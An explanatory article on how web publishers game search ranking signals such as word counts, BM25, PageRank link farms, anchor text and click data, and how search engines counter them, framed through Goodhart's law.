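# How Low-Value Pages Exploit Search Ranking Signals: Goodhart's Law in Web Search

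## What does a search engine reward, and how does it differ from what helps the user?

People use a search engine to find helpful pages, but the engine cannot observe whether a page helps. It instead ranks pages by what it can measure, such as the words on a page, the links to it, the clicks it gets, and the reputation of its site. Pages that score well on these measures are usually more helpful than those that score badly. But publishers earn money from visitors, and many have found ways to raise their pages' scores without making the pages more helpful. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after an economist's 1975 remark about monetary policy.

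*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product searches, including "best headphones", for a year on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Google's *Write high quality reviews* covers most of what would make a page helpful for that search: measurements of performance, photographs or other evidence that the reviewer handled the product, drawbacks as well as benefits, and a first-hand reason for each pick. A less helpful page, written by someone who has never touched any of the headphones, might list fifteen products, each with its own heading, a paragraph reworded from the manufacturer's description, and a link to a shop. Software that counts words and headings can rate this page as highly as the helpful one.

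Bevendorff and colleagues found that, on average, pages nearer the top of the results were longer, had more headings for the amount of text, had more repetitive text and carried more shop links. These averages over millions of results cannot predict where a single page will rank, and they do not show that search engines reward any of these features themselves.

### How a page gets its rank

Google Search works in three stages. In crawling, programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. In indexing, software analyses the text, images and video, groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent each group, and stores the result in a large database called the index. In ranking, when someone types a query, machines search the index for matching pages and order them by what Google describes as "hundreds of factors". Many pages don't make it through all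 three stages. Google doesn't accept payment for a higher place in these results, which it keeps separate from its advertisements, so a publisher who wants to be first for "best headphones" has to do well on the ranking factors.

A ranking signal is any measured feature of a page, a site or user behaviour that a search engine uses to order results. Google lists several in its guide to its ranking systems, including the links between pages (through PageRank, a formula that scores a page by the links pointing to it), how recent a page is when the query calls for news, and the words in a site's domain name. Someone might register a name containing "best-places-to-eat-lunch" hoping to rank higher for that search, and Google runs a separate system to stop such names from earning too much credit. The words carry some information, since an honest lunch guide might well choose the same name, but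 the name costs very little to register and has no effect on the quality of the advice.

### The stand-ins between help and a score

A search engine ought to maximise user benefit, or how much a page helps the person who searched. Because user benefit is hard to measure, everything the engine works with is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in its place. Several proxies form a chain, and some information about user benefit is lost at each step.

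The first loss of information about what the user wants happens in the query, because people type so little. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) cites query-log studies that found an average query length of 2.35 words in 1999 and 3.08 in 2012. The query "best headphones" leaves out the buyer's budget and whether they want to go running or mix records. An engine also can't look up a fixed value for a page's usefulness, because that depends on what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a government page on immigration is very useful to someone applying for a visa and useless to someone who wants a football score.

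Even if a search engine could ask every searcher to judge its results, those judgments would not be the same as a measure of benefit. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) treats the judgment of a person who had the need and knows the subject as the best evidence available, and calls it "gold". But it also notes that people can be satisfied with a wrong answer or dissatisfied with a right one. Someone who buys headphones, for example, finds out whether the advice was good some weeks after closing the page.

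Gold verdicts are also expensive. Thomas and colleagues cite one exercise in TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, that occupied six contractors for two to four weeks. Such an exercise typically covers only a few tens of queries. So companies and researchers mostly use raters who judge pages for other people's searches. Such a rater was not looking for headphones and may know nothing about them. The rater can see that a page is on topic and looks professional, but will struggle to tell whether the reviewer ever wore the headphones. Language models now do a growing share of this judging, and they too are judging pages for other people's searches.

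Clicks come in enormous numbers from real searchers with real needs. But people click after reading a title and a line or two of text, so a click reflects how useful a page looked in the results. Thomas and colleagues warn that an engineer may be reassured when a new measure of relevance agrees with clicks, when both are responding to query words in the title rather than to relevance.

Search engines have to do most of their ranking with features that software can compute for any page. Google's index covers hundreds of billions of pages and other items, too many for people to read, and most will never collect many clicks for a given query. Engineers can still use raters and clicks to check and tune the ranking. A rater who knows nothing about headphones will overrate some pages and underrate others, but errors in the computed features tend to favor the publisher, who writes the words, chooses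 the headings, can arrange for some of the links, and will use them all to raise the page's ranking.

Measures that stand in for usefulness can mislead even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In early rounds of TREC's web task, several teams tested whether hyperlink data improved search and concluded that it made no difference at best and probably did harm. Thomas and colleagues point out that links are in fact extremely useful in web search. The teams reached the wrong conclusion because the test queries and relevance criteria did not resemble what people do on the web.

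Justin Zobel, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, said in a 2007 talk, *Measures of Measurements*, that a system's ability to help users is "only weakly connected" to the measurement of that ability, through assumptions that researchers may not know they are making. His paper *When Measurement Misleads* (2022) makes a stronger claim about the standard laboratory experiment, in which researchers score a search system against a fixed collection of pages and relevance judgements. Zobel argues that the gap between the score and human satisfaction cannot be closed, even by fixing sloppy experiments and badly chosen formulas, because any such score is an incomplete picture of human activity. BCS IRSG, a British specialist group, reproduces this claim in *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems*. Zobel cautions that a better score does not mean a better method, and advises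 anyone who has optimised a system for one measure to check the result by some other means.

Thomas and colleagues consider it a reasonable hypothesis that the gap cannot close, but they ask how small a gap would be small enough and how to measure it. Those questions are more useful to someone choosing between two laboratory measures, though they leave out how the gap changes in web search. Bevendorff and colleagues take up Zobel's argument and add that people who optimise against the engine can widen the gap. A relevance measure might agree with searchers nearly every time on pages written without ranking in mind, and do far worse on pages written to score well on it.

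### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for monetary growth, relying on relationships that had held in past data. In an account reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some weakening was to be expected after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74. But he noticed that the relationships seemed to fail worst for the quantities the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he offered, as a "humorous, throwaway line", the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

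Most people now know Goodhart's law through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is easier to remember, and it suggests people changing their behaviour because they are being assessed, which is how the problem arises in search. But it describes a single measure, while Goodhart's original describes a relationship between two things. An engine can count the word "headphones" just as accurately after a publisher has stuffed it into a page forty times, but pages with many mentions of headphones no longer tend to be useful to people who want them. Deepak P and colleagues apply the law to early search engines, arguing that rewarding the match between query and page gave authors a reason to write for the match, and that the match then became a less reliable sign of relevance.

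The two versions also differ in strength. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse, while Strathern's wording suggests that any measure is spoiled once somebody aims at it. The history of links favours the weaker claim. Publishers have been faking links for more than twenty years, and Google still counts PageRank, much altered, among its core ranking systems. A signal can lose part of its meaning and remain worth using. (Later writers have distinguished several ways in which the regularity can break.)

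### Search engine optimisation, gaming and fraud

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing a page or its surroundings so that it ranks higher, and it can also help users. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* recommends it as a way of helping search engines interpret a page and users find it. For example, a tester might have excellent measurements of forty headphones but publish them as a picture on a page titled "Our March results". Typing the numbers out as text and putting "headphones" in the title will probably raise the page's rank, and will help searchers who would otherwise have missed it. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80 per cent of web pages use SEO in some form, so its presence is hardly evidence of bad faith.

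Gaming is raising a ranking signal without raising user benefit. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* (2005) defines spam in nearly the same way, as any action that boosts a page's rank without improving its true value. The paper applies this definition to optimisers who called their methods "ethical" because they targeted only searches related to the page's topic. Its example is the query "Kaiser pharmacy". The second result on a major search engine was little use to someone looking for a pharmacy, because it came from a site with a few lines of dictionary definitions repeated over thousands of pages, each linking to dozens of others.

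Google distinguishes spam from legitimate optimization by its purpose. Its spam policies cover techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that these policies have explicitly included AI-written answers since 15 May 2026. Purpose is as hard to judge as value to the user, because a search engine can't directly observe either one. The same edit, such as an extra heading, may be honest SEO on one page and gaming on another.

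Fraud differs from gaming ranking signals, though Google's policies cover both on the same page. The policies list malware (software designed to harm a computer or its user) and sites that impersonate a company's customer support to take people's money. Fraudsters may well game ranking signals to find victims, and some hack respectable sites and plant pages there. But fraud definitely harms the visitor, and it involves something an investigator can look for, such as a malicious file or a false identity. Gaming typically produces only a low-value page, one that gives visitors little or nothing they couldn't get from other available pages. The second headphones page is legal and contains no malware, but its reader loses a few minutes and perhaps buys a mediocre pair without learning that a better page existed.

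### Why rank is worth money

Searchers' attention falls off steeply as they move down a list of results, so high-ranking pages get far more visitors than low-ranking ones. Publishers earn money from those visitors mainly through advertisers, who pay for ads to be displayed or clicked whether or not the surrounding text is useful. Google describes an extreme case in which sites promise a free tool, such as one for merging PDF files, but lead visitors to deceptive ads.

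The other way is the affiliate page, which earns a commission when readers follow its links to a shop and buy something. In an invented but plausible example, a headphones page draws 10,000 visitors a month, 2% of them spend $100 each, and the shop pays a 4% commission, so the page earns $800 a month. If it slips down the results and draws only 500 visitors, it earns $40, even though its content hasn't changed. Buying twenty pairs to test would cost the publisher $2,000 at $100 each, plus the time spent testing, and wouldn't raise the commission on each sale. Testing pays only if it brings in more visitors or persuades more of them to buy, and it brings in more visitors from search only to the extent that the ranking signals reflect it. The page also earns no commission when it persuades readers to keep their old headphones.

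Affiliate sellers depend on readers' trust, which should discourage careless publishing. Bevendorff and colleagues explain that this restraint is weak in search because people already trust the search engine and extend that trust to pages near the top. Because relevance is measured imperfectly, they argue, affiliates put their effort into ranking well instead of writing good reviews. This incentive doesn't determine how any particular publisher behaves. A site with returning readers has a reputation to protect, and Google accepts that some affiliate pages are good, with original reviews, rigorous testing and real comparisons. But a careless page earns the same commission as a good one and is much cheaper to make.

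Low production costs matter most for products that few people search for. Bevendorff and colleagues tracked queries that included "best anvils" as well as "best headphones". Hardly any publisher will pay for a careful test of anvils to earn the commissions. But a page that costs almost nothing to make needs only an occasional sale to be profitable, and a publisher who can produce one with a template, hired writers or AI can produce thousands, one for every product someone might look up.

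## How can a page without value score well on words and links?

A publisher who makes a page for every product still has to get those pages ranked. The two oldest ranking signals are the words on a page and the links that point to it, and researchers have published formulas for both that anyone can work through by hand. Google's current formulas are secret and certainly more complicated, but the published ones show how much a publisher can gain by adding words or arranging links, and roughly how much effort that takes.

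### Counting words

Early web search engines ranked pages mainly by how well their text matched the query. A standard measure, TF-IDF, multiplies two numbers for each word in the query. Term frequency (TF) is the share of the page's words that are the query word. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that appear on fewer pages, so "headphones" counts for more than "best". In an example from Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's spam taxonomy, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears on 4 of the 40 pages in a collection, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. The page's author can't really control how many other pages mention apples, but can double the score by replacing six of the page's other words with "apple".

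A page without value can score well on words through keyword stuffing, which means repeating the words of a likely query. The practice was so common in the 1990s that Deepak P and colleagues use it as evidence of how search engines worked at the time. The companies kept their formulas secret, but publishers would have had little reason to stuff their pages if the engines had not been counting words.

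Word counts could fail even when nobody was trying to exploit them. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which presented the prototype of Google, Brin and Page (1998) complained that one major search engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". Two thirds of the page's text matched the query, a much higher share than would be possible in a long, informative biography.

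Repetition helps a page rank for one query. The taxonomy also describes methods for drawing traffic from many queries. Some publishers copied whole dictionaries into a page. This works best for rare words, because so few other pages contain them that even a poor match can reach the top results. Others scattered their keywords through a copied news article, which made the repetition harder for software to filter out. Others joined sentences from several sources. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) adds article spinning, in which the publisher rewords copied text because engines often penalise duplicates.

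Stuffed text is unpleasant to read, and a visitor who sees it may leave before clicking an advertisement, so many publishers hid it. They could print keywords in the same colour as the background, or use cloaking, sending one page to the search engine's crawler and a different one to visitors. They could also fill the keywords meta tag, a field that describes a page to software and that browsers don't display. Brin and Page reported in 1998 that attempts to use such data in web search had largely failed because publishers abused any text that readers would not see. Search engines later gave the tag little weight or ignored it. It is one of the few signals that fit Strathern's stronger wording of Goodhart's law, because dishonest authors could fill it with anything without changing the visible page and honest authors gained little by filling it in carefully.

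### What BM25 prevents

Search engineers also changed how they counted. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still a standard in text search, gives a page this score for each word in the query:

IDF × tf × (k1 + 1) / (tf + k1 × (1 − b + b × L))

Here tf is the number of times the word appears on the page, and L is the page's length divided by the average length. The engineer chooses k1, which sets how quickly repetition stops helping, and b, which sets how much the formula penalizes long pages. Values between 1.2 and 2 for k1 and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b usually work well.

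On a page of average length, L and the expression in the inner brackets both equal 1. With k1 = 1.2, the score before multiplying by IDF is 2.2 × tf / (tf + 1.2). One occurrence of "headphones" gives 1.00, five give 1.77 and fifty give 2.15. The score stays below 2.2 however often the word appears. If the engine just counted words, a page with fifty mentions would score ten times as much as a page with five. Under BM25 it scores about 21% more, and the repetition makes the page much worse to read.

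The ceiling exists because the model behind BM25 assumes that an author first chooses topics and then uses the words for those topics more often than other words. The word count is only a clue to which topics the author chose. One mention of headphones might be an aside, but five make it likely that the page is about headphones, so further mentions add little to the score. The maximum score means that the page is almost certainly on topic, which is all the formula was designed to estimate. A page of invented test results can reach that score as easily as a page of real ones.

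The adjustment for length counters dumping. Suppose a publisher pastes in so much text that a page is ten times the average length. With b = 0.75, a word that occurs once on this page scores 0.21, compared with 1.00 on a page of average length. The page now matches thousands of queries, but each only weakly, so it will usually rank below any page of normal length that contains the same words.

Brin and Page built a similar limit into the first version of Google. A word's weight rose with its count at first, but the gains "quickly taper off", and past a certain point more mentions did not help. They also designed the ranking so that no single factor could have too much influence.

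### What BM25 leaves open

The ceiling applies separately to each word on each page, so a publisher who has nearly reached it for "headphones" can still add another word or make another page.

Suppose someone searches for "headphones swimming" and, for simplicity, that the two words have the same IDF. A careful tester has published a general guide of average length that mentions headphones fifty times and swimming once, in a sentence about which pair survived the pool. It scores 2.15 + 1.00 = 3.15. Another publisher, who has tested nothing, makes a page of the same length called "Best headphones for swimming" that uses each word five times. It scores 1.77 + 1.77 = 3.55 and ranks higher. The publisher can then replace "swimming" with "running", "sleeping" or "small ears" and get 3.55 again for each new phrase. The tester's guide can't match that score for every phrase without growing much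 longer, and the extra length would lower its score under the formula.

Five mentions on a page read naturally, so this publisher doesn't need hidden text, and a spam filter has little to detect. A page about swimming headphones may also be useful to a swimmer, if someone has tested the headphones in water. BM25 removed most of the benefit of stuffing a single page with keywords, but publishers still had a reason to make a separate page for every phrase that people search for.

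Publishers had already worked out how to make such pages cheaply when Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina wrote their taxonomy in 2005. Engines gave extra weight to words in a page's title, and some also read the words in its address. The taxonomy shows addresses that begin with phrases like "buy-canon-rebel-20d-lens-case", with a matching one for each camera model. Some publishers set up their servers to answer to any name within their domain, so a new phrase didn't require a new registration.

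### The random surfer

A publisher writes all the words on its own page, a weakness that links seemed to fix. Other people decide whether to link to a page, and Brin and Page reasoned that they would mostly link to pages they thought worth visiting. Google still matched words, but it used links to judge which of the matching pages were important.

HITS, another algorithm from the late 1990s, lacks this advantage because it also scores pages on their outgoing links, while PageRank counts only incoming ones. HITS gives each page one score for being a good source and another for being a good list of sources. A publisher could raise the second score by linking to famous sites, and the quickest way was to copy a web directory, with thousands of links that its editors had chosen.

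Brin and Page explain PageRank through an imaginary "random surfer". The surfer starts on a random page and clicks a random link, then another, and never goes back. At each step there is a 15% chance that the surfer gets bored and jumps to a page picked at random from the whole web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run. Pages with many links pointing to them get more visits, and so do pages with a few links from places the surfer often visits. As a formula, the PageRank of a page is:

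(1 − c)/N + c × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's PageRank divided by its number of outgoing links)

N is the number of pages on the web, and c, the damping factor, is the chance that the surfer clicks a link instead of jumping. Brin and Page usually set c to 0.85. Their printed formula omits N, but leaving N out multiplies every score by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. The average page has a PageRank of about 1/N.

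The first part of the formula matters most to a spammer. Every page gets (1 − c)/N, or 0.15/N, from the surfer's random jumps, even if nobody has ever linked to it or read it. The amount is tiny, but a publisher who can make pages cheaply can collect it many times over.

### A farm of 100 pages

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how a spammer can collect PageRank most efficiently. In their model, the spammer has one target page to promote and a fixed number, k, of farm pages that exist only to help it. In the best arrangement, every farm page links only to the target, and the target links back to the farm pages.

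Suppose there are 100 farm pages and no links from the rest of the web. Call the target's score t and the score of each farm page f. The target divides its score among 100 outgoing links, so each farm page gets its 0.15/N from random jumps plus a hundredth of 0.85t:

f = 0.15/N + 0.0085t

Each farm page has only one outgoing link, so it passes 0.85f to the target. The target gets this from 100 pages, plus its own 0.15/N:

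t = 0.15/N + 85f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

t = 0.15/N + 12.75/N + 0.7225t

and moving the last term to the left gives

0.2775t = 12.9/N, so t ≈ 46.5/N.

The general formula is t = (1 + ck) / ((1 + c)N), which for this farm is 86 / (1.85N). The target's PageRank is about 46.5 times that of the average page, although no page outside the farm links to it.

The links back to the farm pages account for most of this. If the target had no outgoing links, its score would be only 12.9/N. The links make a surfer who reaches the target alternate between farm pages and the target until they get bored, which multiplies the score by about 3.6.

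The farm doesn't create any PageRank. Its 101 pages have a combined score of exactly 101/N, the same as 101 average pages. But the target holds 46% of that total, and the spammer doesn't care how the other pages rank.

Unlike a BM25 score, the target's PageRank has no ceiling until the spammer owns a large part of the web. Each additional farm page adds about 0.46/N, and the ten-thousandth adds as much as the first. An engine can reduce this effect by using the logarithm of PageRank. The spammer then needs ten times as many pages for each equal increase in score, but the score still rises as they add pages.

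Data from 2003 give an idea of how far a farm could get. The taxonomy describes an index of about 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. The top 86 sites held 5% of all PageRank and the next 665 held another 5%, or roughly 18,000 and 2,300 times the average per site. By the farm formula, a spammer would need about 5,000 sites to match the average of the second group. This was no longer absurd, since registering domains and hosting sites had become much cheaper in the preceding few years. Researchers inspected about 50 sites from the second group and judged almost 20% to be spam. The sample was small, so the percentage is rough, but some spammers had clearly reached the top 751 sites.

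### What the PageRank authors expected

Brin and Page knew that people would try to manipulate Google. Their 1998 paper mentions "numerous companies" that specialised in manipulating search engines for profit, and calls this a serious problem that had not arisen in earlier research on small, controlled collections. But they were optimistic about links, and wrote that one variation of PageRank "can make it nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system" to get a higher ranking.

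In the variation, a bored surfer jumps only to one page or a selected group of pages, instead of to any page on the web. A farm page then loses its 0.15/N, and the isolated farm of 100 pages scores zero. So the claim holds up well against the farm, but not for ordinary PageRank, in which every page gets a share of the random jumps. Later defences such as TrustRank build on the idea of restricting the jumps.

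The variation still leaves spammers one way to raise a page's score, which is to get links from pages that the surfer does visit. Page and Brin considered this in a companion report, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), written with Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd. They argued that a page could get a high score only by persuading an important page, or many unimportant ones, to link to it. At worst, someone might buy links on important sites, and they thought this was under control because it cost money. But the cost deters only buyers who expect to earn less than they pay, and a high ranking on Google was about to become very valuable.

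### Links from other people's pages

The farm equations also show how much an outside link can add to the target's PageRank. Suppose a popular page has 1,000 times the average PageRank and 50 outgoing links, one of which points to the target. That link passes 0.85 × 20/N = 17/N to the target. The loop between the target and its farm multiplies this by 3.6, so the target gains about 61/N. This is more than the farm's 100 pages provided, and the spammer would need another 133 farm pages for the same increase.

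Some of these links were free, because blogs, guest books and message boards let visitors post comments containing links. In the taxonomy's invented example, a reader praises a story and invites everyone to read about a trip to Las Vegas, with a link to an online casino. Spammers had started with guest books, and from 2003 they used software to post on blogs in bulk. Each link was worth little but cost almost nothing to post, and the blog's owner had to remove it. The owner of such a page had not recommended the casino and might not have known the link was there.

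Spammers also bought expired domain names. Other sites often keep linking to an abandoned site for some time, so the buyer gets links that were meant for the previous owner's work. Some spammers published something useful, such as a copy of a software manual, and hid links on those pages to the page they wanted to promote. People who linked to the manual then unknowingly raised the promoted page's score.

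Spammers could also help one another. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina calculate what happens when the owners of two farms link their targets together and remove the targets' links back to the farm pages. If each farm has 100 pages, each target's score rises from 46.5/N to 86/N, because the targets now pass their scores to each other instead of to the farm pages. The gains are uneven when the farms differ in size. In an example with ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages, every target gains if all ten link to one another, and the smallest farm gains the most. If the targets link in a ring instead, the largest farm does worse than it would alone, and Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina suggest that its owner might leave or charge the others for the loss.

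The same arithmetic applies to a site that has never belonged to a farm. A newspaper or a popular blog has a high PageRank because other people link to it. Selling a link hardly changes its own score, which depends on incoming links, though each of its other links then passes on slightly less. The buyer may gain more than a hundred farm pages could provide. Google forbids buying links to improve rankings, but its crawler can't detect the payment, and a paid link can look exactly like a sincere recommendation in a page's code.

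### Anchor text and J.C. Penney

Link buyers could also choose the words in the links. Google treats the clickable text of a link, called anchor text, as a description of the page it leads to. Brin and Page had good reason to do this, since other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does. Their prototype ranked the White House site first for "Bill Clinton" without having downloaded the page, because so many links described it.

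People could also influence which searches someone else's page appeared for by choosing the words they used to link to it. In 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes asked people to link to a friend's site using the words "talentless hack", and called the result a Google bomb. Farooq recounts the best-known case, from 2006, in which a search for "miserable failure" returned pages associated with George W. Bush. These jokes and protests needed only volunteers to add links.

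J.C. Penney, an American department store, benefited from the same technique on a commercial scale. In February 2011 *The New York Times* reported that Penney had ranked at or near the top of Google's results for months, including the Christmas season, for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". It ranked above Samsonite's own site for "Samsonite carry on luggage". Doug Pierce, a search specialist whom the newspaper asked to investigate, found 2,015 pages on which phrases such as "evening dresses" and "little black dress" linked to Penney's page for dresses. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes. Penney said it had not authorised or known about the links, and dismissed its search consultants.

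Google's staff then lowered Penney's rankings by hand. The newspaper had been tracking 59 searches, for which Penney's average position was 1.3 on 1 February. By 10 February it was 52. The links had been on public pages all along, where Google's crawler could find them, but its systems had still left Penney at the top through the busiest shopping weeks of the year. (In 2012 Google released Penguin, an update that targeted such links automatically.)

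Penney's dress page was useful, since it sold real dresses and many people who searched for "dresses" were probably content to find it. The links were still gaming, because they did nothing for shoppers, and other shops lost customers as a result. Once links are for sale, PageRank is a poor measure of a page's quality, because a bad shop would have gained as much from those 2,015 pages as a good one.

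### Before anyone paid for words and links

According to Brin and Page, 1.5% of web servers were on .com domains in 1993, and over 60% were by 1997. Most early authors who wrote "headphones" many times had a lot to say about headphones, and they linked to other pages because they wanted their readers to see those pages. Nobody was paying them to do either, so repeated words and links were good evidence of what a page was about and what people thought of it.

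Search engines ranked pages by their words before they used links, so publishers learned to manipulate words first. In 1998, publishers still had little reason to fake or buy links because, as Brin and Page noted, existing search engines had made little use of them. Google's early results were good partly because links were still fairly free of manipulation. Its success then gave shops a reason to want links and let popular sites sell them.

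## Do clicks, human ratings and site reputation close the gap?

Publishers could buy or plant links because a link comes from someone other than the searcher. Searchers themselves provide evidence when they click on a result, or when they immediately return from it to try another. Search companies also pay people to rate pages, and they track which sites have been reliable. These signals reflect user benefit more directly than counts of words or links, so they should be harder to fake.

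Google disclosed little about how it uses such evidence until the US government sued it for monopolising the search market. The case put internal slides and engineers' explanations on the public record. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified in 2023 that staff tried to avoid "confirming that we use user data" in ranking, according to Search Engine Land. A reporter at the trial thought the aim was to keep people from believing that SEO could manipulate the results, but admitted that their notes on this weren't great. The court ruled against Google in 2024 and decided on remedies in 2025.

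### Learning from clicks

Internal Google slides from the case describe the ten links on a results page as a question to the searcher, "Which result is best?", and the click as the answer. Navboost, a ranking system that dates from about 2005, records how often people clicked each page for each query. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) calls it a "memorization system" in its ruling on remedies, and Lehman told the court to think of it as "just a giant table". It covers 13 months of searches worldwide, as much data as Microsoft's Bing receives in 17 years.

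Suppose most people who search for "headphones swimming" skip the first three results and choose the fourth. The engine can move that page up for the next searcher, whatever words are on it. The SEO consultant AJ Kohn, in Blind Five Year Old's *It's Goog Enough!* (2023), quotes a 2017 presentation in which Lehman wrote of Google's methods: "we hardly look at documents. We look at people." (Lehman added that this was "grossly simplified".)

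A click shows only that a result looked promising, so Google also measures what happens next. Hyung-Jin Kim, an engineer who spent years on Navboost, explained this in a call with Google's lawyers and an expert witness. The notes, published as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), list three fundamental signals of relevance: links, the words on the page, and how long users stayed on a page before going back to the results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* points out that Google had said for years that it did not use these returns to the results, which the search industry calls pogo-sticking.

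The time someone spends on a page doesn't reliably show whether it helped them. A person who comes back after five seconds probably hasn't found good advice on headphones, but might have found a price. Another person looking for the price might stay for three minutes because it comes after an essay. According to a 2020 Google slide deck that Kohn quotes, engineers start with a small set of results they already know to be good or bad, look at what users do with each kind, and use those patterns to interpret everyone else's behaviour. This yields only "statistical correlations", the kind of relationship Goodhart's law is about, because people are "different and erratic".

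Clicks also cover the web unevenly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Pandu Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, describes Navboost as an important signal among perhaps more than a hundred. It helps cut the tens of thousands of pages that Google retrieves for a query to several hundred, but many pages have no clicks. New pages start with none, and Nayak testified that engineers have to compensate for this or the results go stale. More data doesn't necessarily help. In 2017 Google reduced the click data Navboost uses from 18 months to 13 and found no meaningful change in the quality of its results.

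### Position bias

People can click only on results that the engine shows them, and they mostly click near the top. In 2005 Thorsten Joachims and colleagues at Cornell University tested whether people do this because the top results are better. They asked students to answer questions using Google and tracked the students' eyes as they read the results. The researchers secretly swapped the first two results for some students and reversed the order of the whole page for others.

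The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first much more. They still favoured the first position after the researchers swapped the two results, even when judges had found the second result's description more relevant. When the researchers reversed the order of the whole page, students clicked further down on average, which suggests that their clicks reflected some information about relevance as well as trust in Google.

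An engine that uses such clicks without correction will reinforce its own mistakes. Google nearly did this with an early signal that compared how often people clicked a link with how often they saw it. Nayak described the problem in another conversation from the case, recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The first result for "currency conversion" might be reasonable but no better than the second. It would still get more clicks, and the signal would have kept it first. A Google engineer developed a version that adjusted for a result's position.

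Kohn describes a published method that makes this correction by dividing a page's clicks by the number an average page would get in the same place. Suppose the first result usually gets clicks from 30% of searchers and the fourth from 7%. A page in first place with 27% has a ratio of 0.9, so it is doing slightly worse than expected. A page in fourth place with 10% has a ratio of 1.43 and probably deserves to move up. Kohn believes Navboost works roughly like this, based on a system of the same name at Pinterest. The correction doesn't help a page in 300th place, because hardly anyone sees it.

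Google has another way to reduce position bias when it compares two versions of its ranking system. It mixes results from both into one list and uses people's clicks to decide which version did better. Both versions have results near the top, so neither gains much from position. But a result can still win clicks because of its title.

### Titles that promise too much

Publishers can use a page's title to attract clicks, even though they can't choose where the page ranks. "We drowned 40 headphones and only one survived" will attract more clicks than "Swimming headphones: test results", even if the publisher never ran that test. Correcting for position doesn't help, because the page gets more clicks than its position explains and the formula attributes the extra clicks to the page itself.

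Quick returns to the search results expose some low-value pages, because readers leave when they find nothing useful. But a well-written headphone review with invented test results can escape this check. Its readers may stay as long as readers of an honest review, then buy the headphones and stop searching, so the search looks successful in the engine's records.

Nayak testified that experiments on live searchers can be extremely misleading for this reason. When Google moves clickbait down, some users go looking for it, and the experiment registers a loss although the search results have improved. He said small improvements in page quality tended to go with slightly worse experimental results. He gave no figures in open court, and Google had an interest in playing down its click data, because the government argued that this data gave it an unfair advantage over rivals. Nayak's account and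 Lehman's slides can both be right, since clicks can be one of Google's best signals and still reward misleading titles.

### Fake clicks

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because clicks are a poor proxy for a better user experience and are easy to manipulate. A publisher can write a program that searches for a phrase, ignores the other results, clicks on the publisher's page and stays there for several minutes. The program can pass for many people by sending each visit through a different internet connection.

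The number of fake visits needed depends on how many real people search for the query. A page in fourth place usually gets 7% of clicks, and its publisher might want to raise that rate by 15%, to about 8%, over Navboost's 13 months. If people search for "best headphones" 100,000 times a month, this would take about 15,000 fake visits. For a phrase that people search for 20 times a month, it would take three.

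An engine can protect itself by ignoring differences based on so few clicks, but it then needs another way to rank results for rare queries. Nayak said that for these queries Google relies mainly on software that interprets the language of the query and the page. Clicks are therefore hardest to fake for popular searches and least informative for rare ones. The publisher from the previous section, who makes separate pages for swimming, running and small ears, mostly targets rare searches.

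Some automated searches distort click data without any intent to deceive. SEO companies use programs to check where their clients rank for thousands of phrases, and these programs usually don't click on anything. Unless the engine removes their searches, every result on the page seems less attractive than it is. An engine can recognise a carelessly written program by its speed or regularity, but people who write programs to pose as users can make them imitate how people search.

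### What raters can and cannot see

Google therefore relies more on people's judgments than on clicks to decide whether a change to its rankings is an improvement. Nayak testified that about 16,000 raters around the world score samples of queries and results. They must first study Google's public guidelines, then 160 pages long, and pass a test on them. Google combines their scores into a measure called information satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing all of Wikipedia from the index would lower it by about half a point.

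Under the guidelines, raters give two main ratings. "Needs Met" measures how well the result would serve a person who typed the query. "Page Quality" covers the page itself, including its purpose, the effort that went into it, and whether readers can trust it and the people behind it. Raters are supposed to look up what others have written about a site rather than rely on its own description. They also read the page, so they can give a poor score to a page whose title attracts thousands of clicks.

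Raters' scores shape the systems that rank every page. Google says that raters don't directly affect rankings, which is true in that a low score doesn't push down the page that received it. But Kim explained that, for most signals, engineers run a regression on data that includes page content, clicks and raters' labels. The remedies ruling describes a newer system, RankEmbed, that learns from raters' scores and a sample of search logs. If raters give high scores to pages with photographs of the product, such a system may learn to favour photographs on millions of pages that no rater has opened.

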